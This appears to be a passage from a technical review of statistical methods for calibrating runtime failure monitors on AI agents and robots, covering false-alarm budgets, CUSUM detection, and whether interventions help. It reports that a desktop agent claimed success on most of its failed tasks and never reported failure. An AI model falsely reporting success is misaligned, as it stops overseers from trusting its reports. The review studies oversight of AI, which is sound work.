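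Choosing the lowest threshold with an observed false-alarm rate of 5% or less doesn't give this confidence, because an observed rate is about as likely to be too low as too high. Tong and colleagues tried this simple rule on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with about 500 harmless cases, and the true rate exceeded 5% in about half of them. Cross-validation, which averages the observed rate over five parts of the data, did no better. The conformal threshold differs from the simple rule only by a small correction, so it also exceeds its budget in nearly half of large calibration sets, although only by a little.

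### Testing many candidate thresholds

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. For each candidate, the hypothesis is that its false-alarm rate is above the budget. If the candidate causes k false alarms in n successful runs, the p-value is

p = P(at most k false alarms in n runs, if the rate is α)

A small p-value means that so few false alarms would be unlikely if the rate were above the budget. Suppose that an operator with 100 successful runs and a 10% budget considers four thresholds:

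| Threshold | False alarms in 100 runs | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.003% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 0.7 | 4 | 2.4% |
| 0.6 | 7 | 20.6% |

Each extra threshold tested adds a chance of error, just as each extra check of a run does. Dividing δ among the thresholds is again safe but stricter than necessary. With δ = 5% and four candidates, each has to meet a 1.25% limit, which rules out 0.7. With 100 candidates, the limit falls to 0.05%, which also rules out 0.8.

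Fixed-sequence testing avoids this problem. The operator tests the thresholds from the strictest to the most sensitive, each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first that fails. In the example, the operator approves 0.7. The operator can approve a bad threshold only by approving the first bad one in the sequence, which happens with probability at most δ. The operator has to fix the order before looking at the calibration runs.

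For a single threshold and a limit on false alarms, this leads to the same choice as the exact upper confidence bound, a link that *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) sets out. Learn then Test is more useful for error rates that can both rise and fall as the threshold changes. One example is the share of runs without an alarm that fail anyway. Lowering the threshold removes both failing and successful runs from this group, so the share can move either way. (Limiting this share does require failures among the calibration runs.)

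The method can also set several thresholds at once. Angelopoulos and colleagues tuned an image classifier with two thresholds, one for rejecting unfamiliar images and one for deciding how many possible labels to list. They allowed it to reject at most 5% of ordinary images and to leave the correct label off at most 1% of its lists, with δ = 10%. In 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 8,000 calibration images, one version of the procedure broke a limit in 10% of them, the most δ allows. The classifier still rejected more than 99% of images from a different collection.

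### One threshold against a sequential test

E-valuator combines all of a verifier's scores into a measure of evidence, which requires training a classifier for each step. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is worth the effort. Their monitor raises an alarm as soon as the verifier's latest score crosses a fixed threshold, which they set by either conformal risk control or an upper confidence bound. They gave all the monitors the same scores and calibration data.

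For mathematical reasoning, the monitors were tested on two language models' solutions to problems from MATH. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral 7B solved 26%. Both versions of the single threshold kept false alarms within every budget tested, from 5% to 50%, as did E-valuator with a threshold calibrated on successful runs. E-valuator with the threshold from Ville's inequality exceeded the 5% and 10% budgets on Mistral's solutions, much as it had in Sadhuka and colleagues' own tests.

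The calibrated E-valuator and the upper-confidence-bound monitor detected similar shares of failures, and conformal risk control detected somewhat more than the upper-confidence-bound monitor. On average, the single-threshold monitors raised their correct alarms about halfway through the solution, while E-valuator raised its correct alarms much later. These averages include only the failures that each monitor detected, so E-valuator's average may be later partly because it detected some failures late that a single threshold missed.

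Schirmer and colleagues also monitored harmful output in two datasets. In the Anthropic Red Teaming data, people try to provoke a model over several turns, and the verifier was Llama Guard, a general safety classifier. FineHarm contains single exchanges, and its verifier was a small model trained to detect harm as the text appears. All the monitors stayed within their budgets. The calibrated E-valuator detected more harmful conversations than the other monitors in the Red Teaming data. The single thresholds detected the most in FineHarm and were faster in both datasets.

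The choice of verifier mattered more than the choice of monitor. Detection rates were close to 100% on FineHarm but stayed below 80% on the Red Teaming data. On Mistral's mathematics, the researchers also tried replacing the verifier with a probability that Mistral already computes, the one it gave to the least likely word or word fragment in each step. This replacement lowered the detection rate from more than 90% to about 50% at a false-alarm budget of about 30%.

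These results make a single calibrated threshold the sensible starting point. It needs no extra training, and the calibration runs don't have to cover every possible run length. But it ignores patterns over time. If a verifier's scores are normally lower late in a run, a fixed threshold will be too strict at one end or too loose at the other.

### Two scores and a threshold for each step

Römer and colleagues built FIPER, a monitor for robots that learned a task by imitating people. It combines two scores. The first measures how unfamiliar the camera images are. A small neural network is trained on successful runs to copy the outputs of another network with fixed random weights, and its copying error is larger when the images are unlike those in training. The second measures uncertainty about the robot's next movement. The monitor samples dozens or hundreds of possible movements from the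 robot's controller and calculates their entropy, which is low if the movements cluster around a few options and high if they are scattered.

FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps and raises an alarm only when both sums are above their thresholds. It requires both because the robot may cope with an unfamiliar scene, and successful runs also contain moments of indecision. Requiring both also preserves the guarantee. If each score alone would cause false alarms in at most 5% of successful runs, the two together can't cause more. If either score could trigger an alarm, the limit would be 10%, and the operator would have to halve each score's budget to keep the total at 5%.

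Römer and colleagues tested a constant threshold, a time-varying band and a per-step threshold. The constant threshold is the conformal threshold on each run's peak score. The band is the average score of successful runs at each step, plus a margin based on each run's largest deviation from that average. Both have a guarantee for the whole run. The per-step threshold has no such guarantee because it uses only the spread of calibration scores at that step. The table shows averages over five tasks and over budgets from 1% to 10%.

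| Alarm when | Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Constant | 59% | 13% |
| | Band | 72% | 16% |
| | Per-step | 91% | 35% |
| Either score is high | Constant | 93% | 57% |
| | Band | 98% | 82% |
| | Per-step | 100% | 95% |

The per-step threshold more than doubled the false-alarm rate because every step gave a successful run another chance to cross it. It also detected more failures, and detected them earlier. The researchers prefer it for FIPER, but the average of its detection rate and its share of successful runs without a false alarm is 78%, the same as for the band. An operator who chooses the per-step threshold in effect accepts a larger false-alarm budget and doesn't know in advance how large it will be.

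Even the thresholds with a guarantee produced more false alarms than their budgets allowed. Römer and colleagues attribute this to the many test runs that used objects of different sizes or new starting positions, since the guarantee covers only conditions like those in calibration. They also trained the unfamiliarity score on the same successful runs that they used to set the thresholds, which violates the proof's assumptions. The score tends to be lower on runs it was trained on, so the threshold comes out too low. The two tasks with real robots had only 10 calibration runs each, and with so few runs the conformal formula gives a finite threshold only for budgets of at least 9.1%.

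Requiring an alarm from both scores works only if each score detects most failures. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, monitored a surgical robot with a camera on its wrist and another at a fixed position. The wrist camera alone detected 95.6% of failures, and the fixed camera alone detected 46.2%. Requiring an alarm from both cameras gave a detection rate of 45.6%, while accepting an alarm from either gave 96.2%, with the same 2.5% false-alarm rate as the wrist camera alone.

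### What the budget does not guarantee

A false-alarm budget doesn't guarantee that the monitor detects many failures. A monitor that scored each run at random would also stay within a 5% budget, but it would detect only about 5% of failures.

The surgical tests come close to this extreme. Huang and colleagues trained a model to predict how the camera image should change when the robot moves. For each of four tasks, such as picking up a needle, they set each score's threshold at the highest value it reached in 19 successful runs. With the wrist camera, a score based on how far the actual image departed from the model's prediction detected 95.6% of 320 failing runs and raised false alarms in 2.5% of 80 successful runs. A score based on the same model's uncertainty about its prediction, calibrated the same way, detected 4.1% of the failing runs and raised no false alarms.

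The budget is also an average over all kinds of runs. Suppose that 90% of a robot's tasks are easy and have a false-alarm rate of 1%, while the other 10% are hard and have a rate of 41%. The overall rate is 5%, but the monitor is nearly useless for the hard tasks. The operator can calibrate separately for each kind of task, as Huang and colleagues did. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) also sets a constant threshold for each task, which about 90% of the successful calibration runs stay below. Each kind of task then needs its own successful runs, so a 5% budget with 95% confidence takes at least 590 successful runs for ten kinds.

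Robots that follow spoken or written instructions often face tasks that are missing from the calibration runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) applies thresholds from known tasks to new ones and finds that the scores of successful runs look similar in both. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also keeps its thresholds unchanged when the tasks change, and states that the guarantee no longer applies. In both cases, only testing can show whether false alarms stay within the budget. (A later section covers recalibration after such changes.)

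### Limiting missed failures instead

The same calculation can limit missed failures if the operator has records of failing runs. The threshold then has to be low enough that few of those runs have peak scores below it. This guarantees a detection rate, but the false-alarm rate depends on how well the score separates failing runs from successful ones.

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applies this to a system that warns drivers when another car is about to come too close. A model predicts the paths of nearby cars, and the system warns the driver if the predicted distance is below a threshold. To miss at most 5% of dangerous situations on average, the method needs more than 19 recorded examples of them, and Luo and colleagues suggest about 30 to keep false alarms low. In tests on real driving data, most with about 50 dangerous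 examples, the share of missed dangers stayed below the limit, and in many setups fewer than 1% of safe situations triggered a warning.

With too few examples, even an excellent score can't prevent false alarms. Luo and colleagues prove that if a method compares scores only by rank and limits misses to a share ε, using T recorded dangers, its false-alarm rate can't be guaranteed to be lower than

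1 − (T + 1)ε

With 9 recorded dangers and a 5% limit on misses, this is 50%.

Their guarantee is also an average over calibration sets, and misses may cluster. They argue that this is acceptable for an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one imminent collision, but less so for a company with a large fleet. They estimate that a high-confidence guarantee would require far more data, on the order of 1/ε² examples. For a 5% limit and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 600 recorded dangers even if the system misses none of them. The exact binomial calculation requires only 59, so the Hoeffding figure overstates how much more data is needed.

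Limiting missed failures is the right choice when a miss is much worse than an unnecessary intervention and the operator can record or simulate enough failures. A driver can ignore a needless warning, but failing to warn the driver may end in a crash. For many other systems, failures are too rare to collect enough of them. If 2% of runs fail, an operator needs about 2,950 runs to collect 59 failures, but only about 60 to collect 59 successes. The recorded failures also have to resemble future ones. This is a stronger assumption than assuming the same of successes, because there are usually more ways to fail than to succeed.

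An operator with enough successful and failed runs can test the limits on false alarms and missed failures together, using the larger of the two p-values. Suppose the operator chooses one threshold in advance and wants 95% confidence that it causes false alarms in at most 10% of successful runs and misses at most 20% of failures. With 100 successful and 60 failed runs, the threshold passes if it causes at most 4 false alarms and misses at most 6 failures. Otherwise, the operator needs a better score, more runs or looser limits.

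## How much warning time does a higher false-alarm rate buy?

Allowing a higher false-alarm rate lets the operator lower the threshold, so some alarms come earlier. How many steps earlier they come depends mostly on how much evidence of failure each step provides.

### Quickest change detection

Statisticians study this trade-off as quickest change detection. A system starts out healthy and begins to fail at some unknown step, after which the monitor's readings follow a different distribution. The alarm should come soon after the change and rarely before it.

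The average run length to a false alarm is the mean number of steps until the alarm sounds in a system that stays healthy forever. These steps may span many runs of the system. The detection delay is the mean number of steps from the change to the alarm.

The standard method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios that Wald's test multiplies, but it never lets the total fall below zero:

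new total = max(0, old total + ln[ P(reading if failing) / P(reading if healthy) ])

Suppose a software agent makes an error in 5% of its steps while healthy and in 25% once it has gone wrong. An error is five times as likely in a failing agent, so it adds ln 5 = 1.61 to the total. A clean step, meaning one without an error, is 0.75/0.95 times as likely, so it subtracts 0.24. With a threshold of 6.9, five errors in a row raise the alarm. The sequence error, clean, clean, error, error, error, clean, error also raises it, taking the total to 1.61, 1.37, 1.14, 2.75, 4.36, 5.96, 5.73 and 7.34.

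The floor at zero speeds up detection when a failure starts late. Without it, the total would fall by an average of 0.144 per healthy step, to about −29 after 200 steps. If the agent then started failing, the total would take about 160 steps to reach the threshold, compared with about 31 with the floor.

Page had no proof that CUSUM was the best possible method. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, recounts that Lorden supplied one in 1971. He judged each method by its worst-case delay, when the change comes at the least convenient step and after the least helpful readings. Among all methods with the same average run length, CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches the shortest possible as that run length grows. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM, with a slight change to the reset, is exactly optimal at every run length. The basic proofs assume independent readings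 and known distributions before and after the change.

### The price of fewer false alarms

A short argument shows how the delay depends on the false-alarm rate. After the change, the total rises by an average of

D = 0.25 × 1.609 − 0.75 × 0.236 = 0.225

per step. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the failing and healthy distributions. Its unit is the nat, which measures information in natural logarithms. Reaching a threshold b therefore takes about b/D steps.

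For false alarms, think of CUSUM as starting a fresh Wald test at every step. By Ville's inequality, a test that starts in a healthy system has a chance of at most e^(−b) of ever reaching the threshold. On average, then, at most one step in e^b starts a test that ends in a false alarm. To get an average run length of at least A, it is enough to set b = ln A, the rule that *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses to decide when a language model has reasoned for long enough. Putting the two halves together gives

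delay ≈ ln A / D

For one false alarm per 1,000 steps, the delay is 6.9/0.225, or about 31 steps. For one per 10,000 steps, it is about 41. Each tenfold cut in false alarms adds only about ten steps to the delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the number of steps between false alarms.

An operator with a budget per run can convert it. In a healthy run of n steps, the chance of a false alarm is roughly 1 − e^(−n/A). For runs of 100 steps, the example gives:

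| False-alarm rate per run | Average run length to a false alarm | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,950 steps | 41 steps |
| 5% | 1,950 steps | 34 steps |
| 10% | 949 steps | 30 steps |
| 20% | 448 steps | 27 steps |

Accepting twenty times as many false alarms makes the alarm sound 14 steps earlier. The stricter setting looks better unless those steps are very valuable.

The formula holds in the limit of very long run lengths and overstates the delay at ordinary ones. In this example, a threshold of 4.6 rather than 6.9 is enough to give an average run length of about 1,400 steps, with a delay of about 20 steps. Simulation or calibration runs can show when a lower threshold is enough. Cutting false alarms tenfold still adds about ten steps to the delay.

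### Weak signals, sudden failures and short runs

If the agent's error rate rises only from 5% to 10%, each step provides 0.021 nats of evidence instead of 0.225. Allowing one false alarm per 1,000 steps then means a delay of about 330 steps, and each tenfold cut in the false-alarm rate adds about 110 more. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the mean of a reading shifts by a tenth of its standard deviation after step 500. CUSUM raised the alarm 60 steps after the change with a threshold of 2, but lowering the threshold to 1 led to a false alarm at step 112. The 60-step delay was lucky, since such a shift provides 0.005 nats per step and a monitor that starts from zero would need more than 200 steps on average.

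Early signals in long agent runs can be weak. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested a language model as a monitor of another model's web research. Halfway through, the monitor ranked a random failing run as riskier than a random successful one 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Ranking runs by the agent's own stated confidence was correct 56% of the time. At the end of the run, when a warning is of little use, the figures were 81% for the monitor and 93% for stated confidence.

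Sudden failures leave little time to collect evidence. Suppose the agent with the 25% error rate deletes the wrong folder five steps after going wrong. An alarm that sounds at every error would catch the change after four steps on average, but it would also sound once in every 20 healthy steps. Any stricter CUSUM threshold needs at least two errors, which take eight steps on average.

In a short run, an alarm with a delay of 31 steps may come after the run has ended, even if the agent has been failing from the start. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied the theory to texts of about 120 tokens in which a language model may start making things up. Of the 2,700 test texts, 943 had invented content. The monitor's 33 measurements per token carry an estimated 3.5 nats, so with one false alarm per 100 tokens the formula gives a delay of 1.3 tokens. The best detector,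 which ran CUSUM on the output of a trained neural network, took 11.5 tokens.

Most of the gap came from the score. The network compressed the 33 measurements into one number carrying only 0.78 nats per token. Rescaling that number cannot help, because the threshold rescales with it. Replacing a simple linear score with a nonlinear one cut the delay from 30.8 to 17.9 tokens, and accumulating the nonlinear scores with CUSUM cut it by another 4.5 tokens. Allowing twice as many false alarms shortened the best detector's delay only from 11.5 to 9.0 tokens. An operator with these results should improve the score before allowing more false alarms.

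But those delays cover only the texts in which the detector caught the start of the invention, which were 24% of the texts at the stricter setting and 19% at the looser one. The share probably fell because more alarms sounded before the invention began, and those do not count as detections. Itkin also calculated an average that counts each miss as a delay of all the remaining tokens. By that measure, the delay with one false alarm per 100 tokens was between 56 and 66 tokens.

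### CURA and the computer-using agent

In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) built a CUSUM monitor for an agent that operates a desktop computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The agent solved 290 of 361 tasks from OSWorld, a standard test of such agents. It reported success at the end of 64 of its 71 failed tasks, and it never reported a failure.

The monitor combines six signals at each step:

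- how often the agent's recent reasoning contains phrases such as "not working" or "going in circles"
- how unusual the step's duration, screen change and amount of text are compared with successful runs
- how far the next screen differs from a prediction learned from successful runs
- the number of tokens that the agent writes
- how the agent's visits are spread over different screens
- whether the agent still reaches new screens

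It puts the signals on a common scale, adds them up, subtracts 0.5 and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero.

This total is not a true log-likelihood ratio, so the rule b = ln A does not apply to it. For a 10% budget, the threshold was 17, which under that rule would mean at most one false alarm in more than 20 million steps, but 6.6% of successful runs had a false alarm. Kumar and colleagues therefore used Learn then Test to set the threshold from successful runs, at 95% confidence. They calibrated two simpler monitors the same way. One applies CUSUM to the token count alone, and the other raises the alarm after a fixed number of steps.

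| Budget | CURA: false-alarm rate | CURA: detection rate | CURA: median lead time | Token count: detection rate | Step count: detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps | 26.8% | 18.3% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps | 33.8% | 33.8% |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps | 38.0% | 46.5% |

The simpler monitors had similar false-alarm rates. CURA detected only one more failure than the token count at the 5% false-alarm budget and six more at 10%. Its advantage was clear only at 20%, where it detected 43 of the 71 failures and the token count detected 27. On completed runs, the token count ranked a random failing run above a random successful one 80% of the time, compared with 83% for a combination of CURA's signals, a difference that could be due to chance. Failing runs tend to be long, so any measure of length will pick out many of them.

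The false-alarm rates in the table come from the same successful runs used to set the thresholds. In 200 random splits with separate calibration and test runs, CURA's false-alarm rates averaged 1.9%, 5.6% and 14.0%, and its corresponding detection rates averaged 24%, 41% and 56%.

CURA's median lead time falls from 42 to 19 steps as the false-alarm budget grows because each median covers only the detected failures, as do the averages in the Highway task. A larger budget adds detections that come late or in short runs, and these lower the median. An operator who chose the budget with the longest median lead time would therefore miss the most failures.

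Half of the agent's failing runs lasted 23 steps or fewer, so they could not have had a 31-step warning. A fairer measure is the share of all failures with at least a given amount of warning. At the 10% false-alarm budget, about 21% of failures had a warning of 31 steps or more. At the 20% budget, the share must be at least as high, because the larger budget does not delay those alarms.

### What the alarms achieved

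To see whether the warnings were useful, Kumar and colleagues reran 70 of the failed tasks with the threshold for the 20% budget. When an alarm sounded, a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, read the task, the plan, the latest steps and the screen. It either gave the agent a short correction or made it plan again, at most twice per task. The alarm sounded in 38 reruns, and the agent solved 23 of the 70 tasks.

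Letting the stronger model plan every task from the start also rescued 23 tasks, the same number as calling on it when an alarm went off, which happened in about half of the runs. But an agent that tries again sometimes succeeds by luck, and Kumar and colleagues say that 13 of the 23 rescues in each group are consistent with such variation. They did not test a supervisor that steps in at random moments. When they reran the 46 successful tasks that had triggered false alarms, the agent failed 8 of them, so the net gain was 15 tasks, from 290 to 305.

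Permanently stopping the agent at the alarm would have been much worse. With a threshold tuned to a 10% false-alarm rate, this would have saved 28% of the tokens the agent wrote but cut the share of solved tasks from 80.3% to 72.3%.

CURA works best on failures in which the agent struggles for a long time. At the 10% budget, it detected 17 of 28 failures in tasks that involved several applications, but only 2 of 9 in the web browser and none of the 5 in the media player and the word processor. The missed runs typically ended quickly, with little repetition and a confident but false claim of success. In one document task, the agent smoothly carried out a plan based on wrong assumptions about the required style. A better threshold would not help with such cases, because the agent's behaviour gives no sign of the error. Detecting them requires checking the plan or the finished work.

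### Warning before it is too late

CURA measures lead time from the alarm to the end of the run, but the failure may have become unavoidable long before the run ends. Suppose a robot knocks a cup off the table at step 50, which makes the task impossible, and searches for it until a time limit at step 500. An alarm at step 100 would have a lead time of 400 steps, even though it came 50 steps too late. The useful warning time is the time between the alarm and the last moment at which an intervention still works.

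Rogers, Lin and Brown (*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, 2026) measured how warning time changes with the false-alarm rate for a simulated robot arm that follows written instructions. They restored the simulator to saved moments in each failing run and let the robot continue from each one, usually four times. Their "point of no return" is the moment after which at most 10% of these attempts succeed, which with four attempts means none. They counted only the alarms that came before that point.

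| Alarm at a predicted failure probability of | False-alarm rate | Failures with an alarm before the point of no return | Median warning before that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |
| 70% | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 50% | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |

Raising the false-alarm rate added a lot of warning time at first. Lowering the threshold from 90% to 70% raised the rate by 11 points, but it caught another 22% of the failures in time and more than doubled the median warning. Lowering it again to 50% raised the rate by another 39 points, caught another 33% of the failures, and added only 30 steps to the median warning. About half of all runs failed, so a 50% threshold triggers an alarm for any run that looks slightly worse than average.

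These figures are rough because they come from 51 failures and 44 successes, and because a robot with a 25% chance of recovering still has a 32% chance of failing all four attempts. Some late points of no return may also reflect the time limit, since a robot with fewer than 100 steps left almost never finished.

For coding agents, the period in which an alarm can still help can be very short. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,184 failed runs that people annotated with the help of a language model. The error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7, the run became unrecoverable around step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble appeared around step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. An alarm at the first visible sign would therefore typically come about 11 steps before the end of the run, but about 4 steps too late to save it. In the same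 study, a language model used as a monitor flagged at most 8.7% of failures before they became unrecoverable.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) continued coding runs from many intermediate points and found more time to intervene. In 60 runs, the most damaging step came a median of 27% of the way through, and the point of no return came a median of 19 steps later. But in 24 of the runs, the agent gave no explicit sign of failure after its first edit.

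The two studies differ partly because they define "unrecoverable" differently. Zhao and colleagues use it to mean that the agent never recovered by itself, though someone else might have been able to help. In one of their examples, a command to enter a project folder fails without an error message at step 2, and the agent starts to build a website in the wrong place. They mark the run as unrecoverable from step 6, and the first error message appears at step 23. A supervisor who noticed at step 15 could still have moved the files. The last moment at which intervening can help therefore depends on the intervention as well as on the run, as Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also found with robot arms.

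## When does acting on an alarm do more harm than good?

An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed, but it can also ruin one that would have succeeded, so a monitor that predicts failures well can still lower the success rate. One agent described in the first section, for example, had a success rate 26 percentage points lower when a monitor could interrupt it.

### Rescued runs and ruined runs

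Vasudev and colleagues derive a simple condition for when intervening helps. They run each task with and without the monitor and compare the outcomes. Let s be the base rate. The recovery rate r is the share of failing runs that succeed when the monitor can intervene, and the disruption rate d is the share of successful runs that fail when it can. The success rate then changes by

s × r − (1 − s) × d

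which is positive when

s > d/(r + d)

If an intervention is as likely to ruin a good run as to rescue a bad one (r = d), intervening helps only when more than half of all runs fail.

The monitor's accuracy affects both rates. The recovery rate is roughly the detection rate times the chance that an intervention rescues a failing run. The disruption rate is roughly the false-alarm rate times the chance that an interruption ruins a good run. In the first section's example, a monitor raised 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones in 1,000 runs, and intervening rescued an average of 14.4 runs. Intervening would ruin just as many if each false alarm had a 29% chance of making a good run fail. In the CURA reruns, the corresponding chance was 17%.

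### A good critic and three agents

Vasudev and colleagues trained a small language model as a critic that predicts at each step whether an agent will fail. On held-out tasks from two benchmarks, it assigned a higher risk to a random failing example than to a random successful one 94% of the time. When the predicted failure probability exceeded 60%, a monitor either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's instructions. The monitor could intervene up to three times per task.

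The researchers tested each response with and without a correction to the critic's probabilities, making four versions. The table shows each agent's success rate without the monitor and with the best of the four. The benchmarks were HotPotQA, GAIA, which has assistant tasks that require web browsing and other tools, and ALFWorld, which has simulated household tasks.

| Agent's language model | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
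|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

Even the best version never raised the success rate on HotPotQA or GAIA. The only statistically clear gain was 2.8 points for Qwen on ALFWorld, where the agent nearly always failed, so the monitor had few successes to disrupt. The critic's training included no ALFWorld tasks, so the 94% figure doesn't measure its accuracy there.

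The harm came from interrupting agents that were about to finish. In every run that failed because of an interruption, the agent would have succeeded within two steps on its own. One task was to name the star of the television series *Roseanne* who appears in *Scream 2*. The agent had the answer at once, but the critic flagged it, so the agent started searching, triggered more alarms and ran out of steps without answering. MiniMax left 46.1% of the HotPotQA questions unanswered with the monitor, compared with 3.3% without it.

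For Qwen on HotPotQA, none of the tested thresholds, from 40% to 90%, matched the 57% success rate without a monitor. The best gave 54%. The critic at its usual threshold gave 51%, and interrupting just as often at random moments gave 49%. Allowing interventions only after step 5 gave 53%, but the same kind of delay removed the gain on ALFWorld, leaving Qwen at 5.8% or lower.

With a perfect critic, the monitor would have intervened only in failing runs, and Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA would have risen slightly, to 64.7%. Letting the agent finish each task twice and always picking the better result would have given 68%, but this approach requires a perfect judge of finished work and suits only tasks that an agent can safely do twice.

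### What a 50-task pilot can show

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, each run with and without the monitor. The operator should switch the monitor on only if the base rate exceeds d/(r + d) by a safety margin. In their own pilot, on 50 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen, r was about 12% and d about 56%. The break-even base rate was therefore

0.56/(0.12 + 0.56) = 82%

The agent failed 89% of the time, so the condition predicted a gain, and the full test of 202 tasks did show one.

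However, this is weaker support for the method than it seems. When all three rates come from the same pilot, the condition holds exactly when the monitor rescued more runs than it ruined, which the operator can see from the success rates. Calculating r and d separately is useful only for predicting the monitor's effect at a different base rate, and here the prediction was poor. In the full test, the agent failed 94.2% of the time without the monitor. At that failure rate, the pilot's r and d predict a gain of 8 points, but the four versions gained between 1.1 and 2.8.

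Small samples are one likely reason. The pilot's percentages match three runs of each task, in which the monitor ruined 9 of 16 successes and rescued 16 of 134 failures. The exact 95% interval for 9 in 16 is 30% to 80%. With r fixed at 12%, that puts the break-even base rate between 71% and 87%. If r were 7%, the low end of its interval, and d were 56%, the break-even rate would be 89%, the same as the observed failure rate. Agents also vary from one run to the next, so an intervention with no effect would still seem to rescue some runs and ruin others, in equal numbers on average. Chance alone would produce at least 16 rescues among 25 changed outcomes about 11% of the time.

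The study's pooled counts for HotPotQA and GAIA are also hard to reconcile with its success rates. For MiniMax, they show 61 rescued and 62 ruined runs, but the model's success rate fell by more than 25 points on both benchmarks. I would rely on the success rates and treat the published values of r and d as rough.

A pilot is still worth running because it can reveal severe harm. If the success rate fell from 64% to 38%, there would be about 13 fewer successes in 50 tasks, and an operator would probably notice. A gain of two or three points would add only about one success.

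### When a robot can still recover

*RESCUE*, the robot-arm study by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, directly measures what an intervention would have achieved. In 1,562 simulated runs, the researchers saved the complete state of the simulator and the robot's controller every 8 or 10 steps. They then restarted the robot from these saved states 128,340 times. In each restart, the robot either carried on as before or first performed a fixed recovery routine, in which it froze, sometimes lowered and opened its gripper, and pulled back its arm.

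A moment is recoverable if at least one available response has a success probability of 50% or more, by a deliberately cautious estimate. The recoverability horizon is the last such moment in a run. It resembles the point of no return in the previous section, but it depends explicitly on the available responses and the time left.

One robot policy, OpenVLA-OFT, failed 66 times on a set of tasks with added disturbances. In 14 of these runs, there was a point at which the robot had at least a 50% chance of succeeding by carrying on. With the recovery routine, there was such a point in 33 runs. In the 13 runs that had one with either response, the routine moved the last such point later by a median of 40 steps, out of a limit of 220. In 32 runs, neither response ever reached a 50% chance, so an alarm at any time could not have made rescue likely with these two responses.

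The same routine did harm when the researchers weakened the robot by adding strong noise to its movements. Of 87 failures, 51 had a recoverable moment if the robot carried on, but only 41 did if it performed the routine first.

Most alarms came after the horizon, but most alarms raised at random would too. In recoverable failures of OpenVLA-OFT, a random alarm came too late about 73% of the time. Late alarms therefore partly reflect how early these failures become hard to reverse.

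### The break-even false-alarm rate

A robot can also stop and start again from the beginning, which remains possible after the horizon has passed. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate how many false alarms this response can afford. They measure every cost in resets. With s as the base rate and H as the detection rate, stopping on alarms costs the same as never intervening when

false-alarm rate = s/(1 − s) × H × (saving from a right alarm)/(cost of a false alarm)

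For OpenVLA-OFT and the monitor that checks whether the arm has stopped making progress, the terms are:

- s/(1 − s) is the number of failing runs per successful run. With a base rate of 13.7%, it is 0.159.
- H is 0.879.
- A right alarm saves the remaining steps of a failing run, 87 on average. The researchers assume that a typical successful run of 97 steps costs as much as 0.1 resets, so the saving is 0.09 resets. The alarm doesn't save the reset itself, because a run that times out needs one too.
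- A false alarm costs one reset, plus 0.30 for completing the task from a fresh start, minus 0.06 for the steps that the abandoned run no longer takes. The total is 1.24.

The break-even false-alarm rate is therefore 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.09/1.24, or about 1%, as stated in the first section. One false alarm cancels the savings from about 14 correct alarms.

A detector that caught every failure at the first step would save all 220 steps, equivalent to 0.23 resets. Even then, the break-even false-alarm rate would be only 2.8% to 3.3% for this robot and 2.0% to 2.4% for another policy, π0.5, which failed less often. The monitors were set to a 5% false-alarm rate, a common choice, and the progress monitor exceeded it. Acting on that monitor's alarms added 0.08 resets to the cost of each completed task, making it about 28% higher than with no intervention.

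None of the four kinds of monitor clearly reduced the cost for either robot policy at full strength. When thresholds were chosen to minimise the cost on separate validation runs, five of the eight combinations of monitor and response produced no alarms in the test. Responding to alarms with the recovery routine instead of a reset cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but still gave no clear saving. Stopping reduced the cost in some tests with a weakened robot. In one where 34% of runs failed, a monitor that reads the controller's internal activity saved 0.04 resets per completed task.

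These limits depend heavily on how much harm a failure does. The weight given to time matters less. When a typical successful run was counted as half a reset instead of a tenth, the progress monitor still added 0.06 resets per task. But the timeouts in the simulator broke nothing. If each failure also caused damage, and a correct alarm came early enough to prevent it, the formula shows that the progress monitor would break even at damage equivalent to about 0.6 resets. If the damage were equivalent to one full reset, the tolerable false-alarm rate would be about 11%. A robot that might drop glassware or injure someone can therefore tolerate far more false alarms than these simulated arms.

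### The same risk with different prospects

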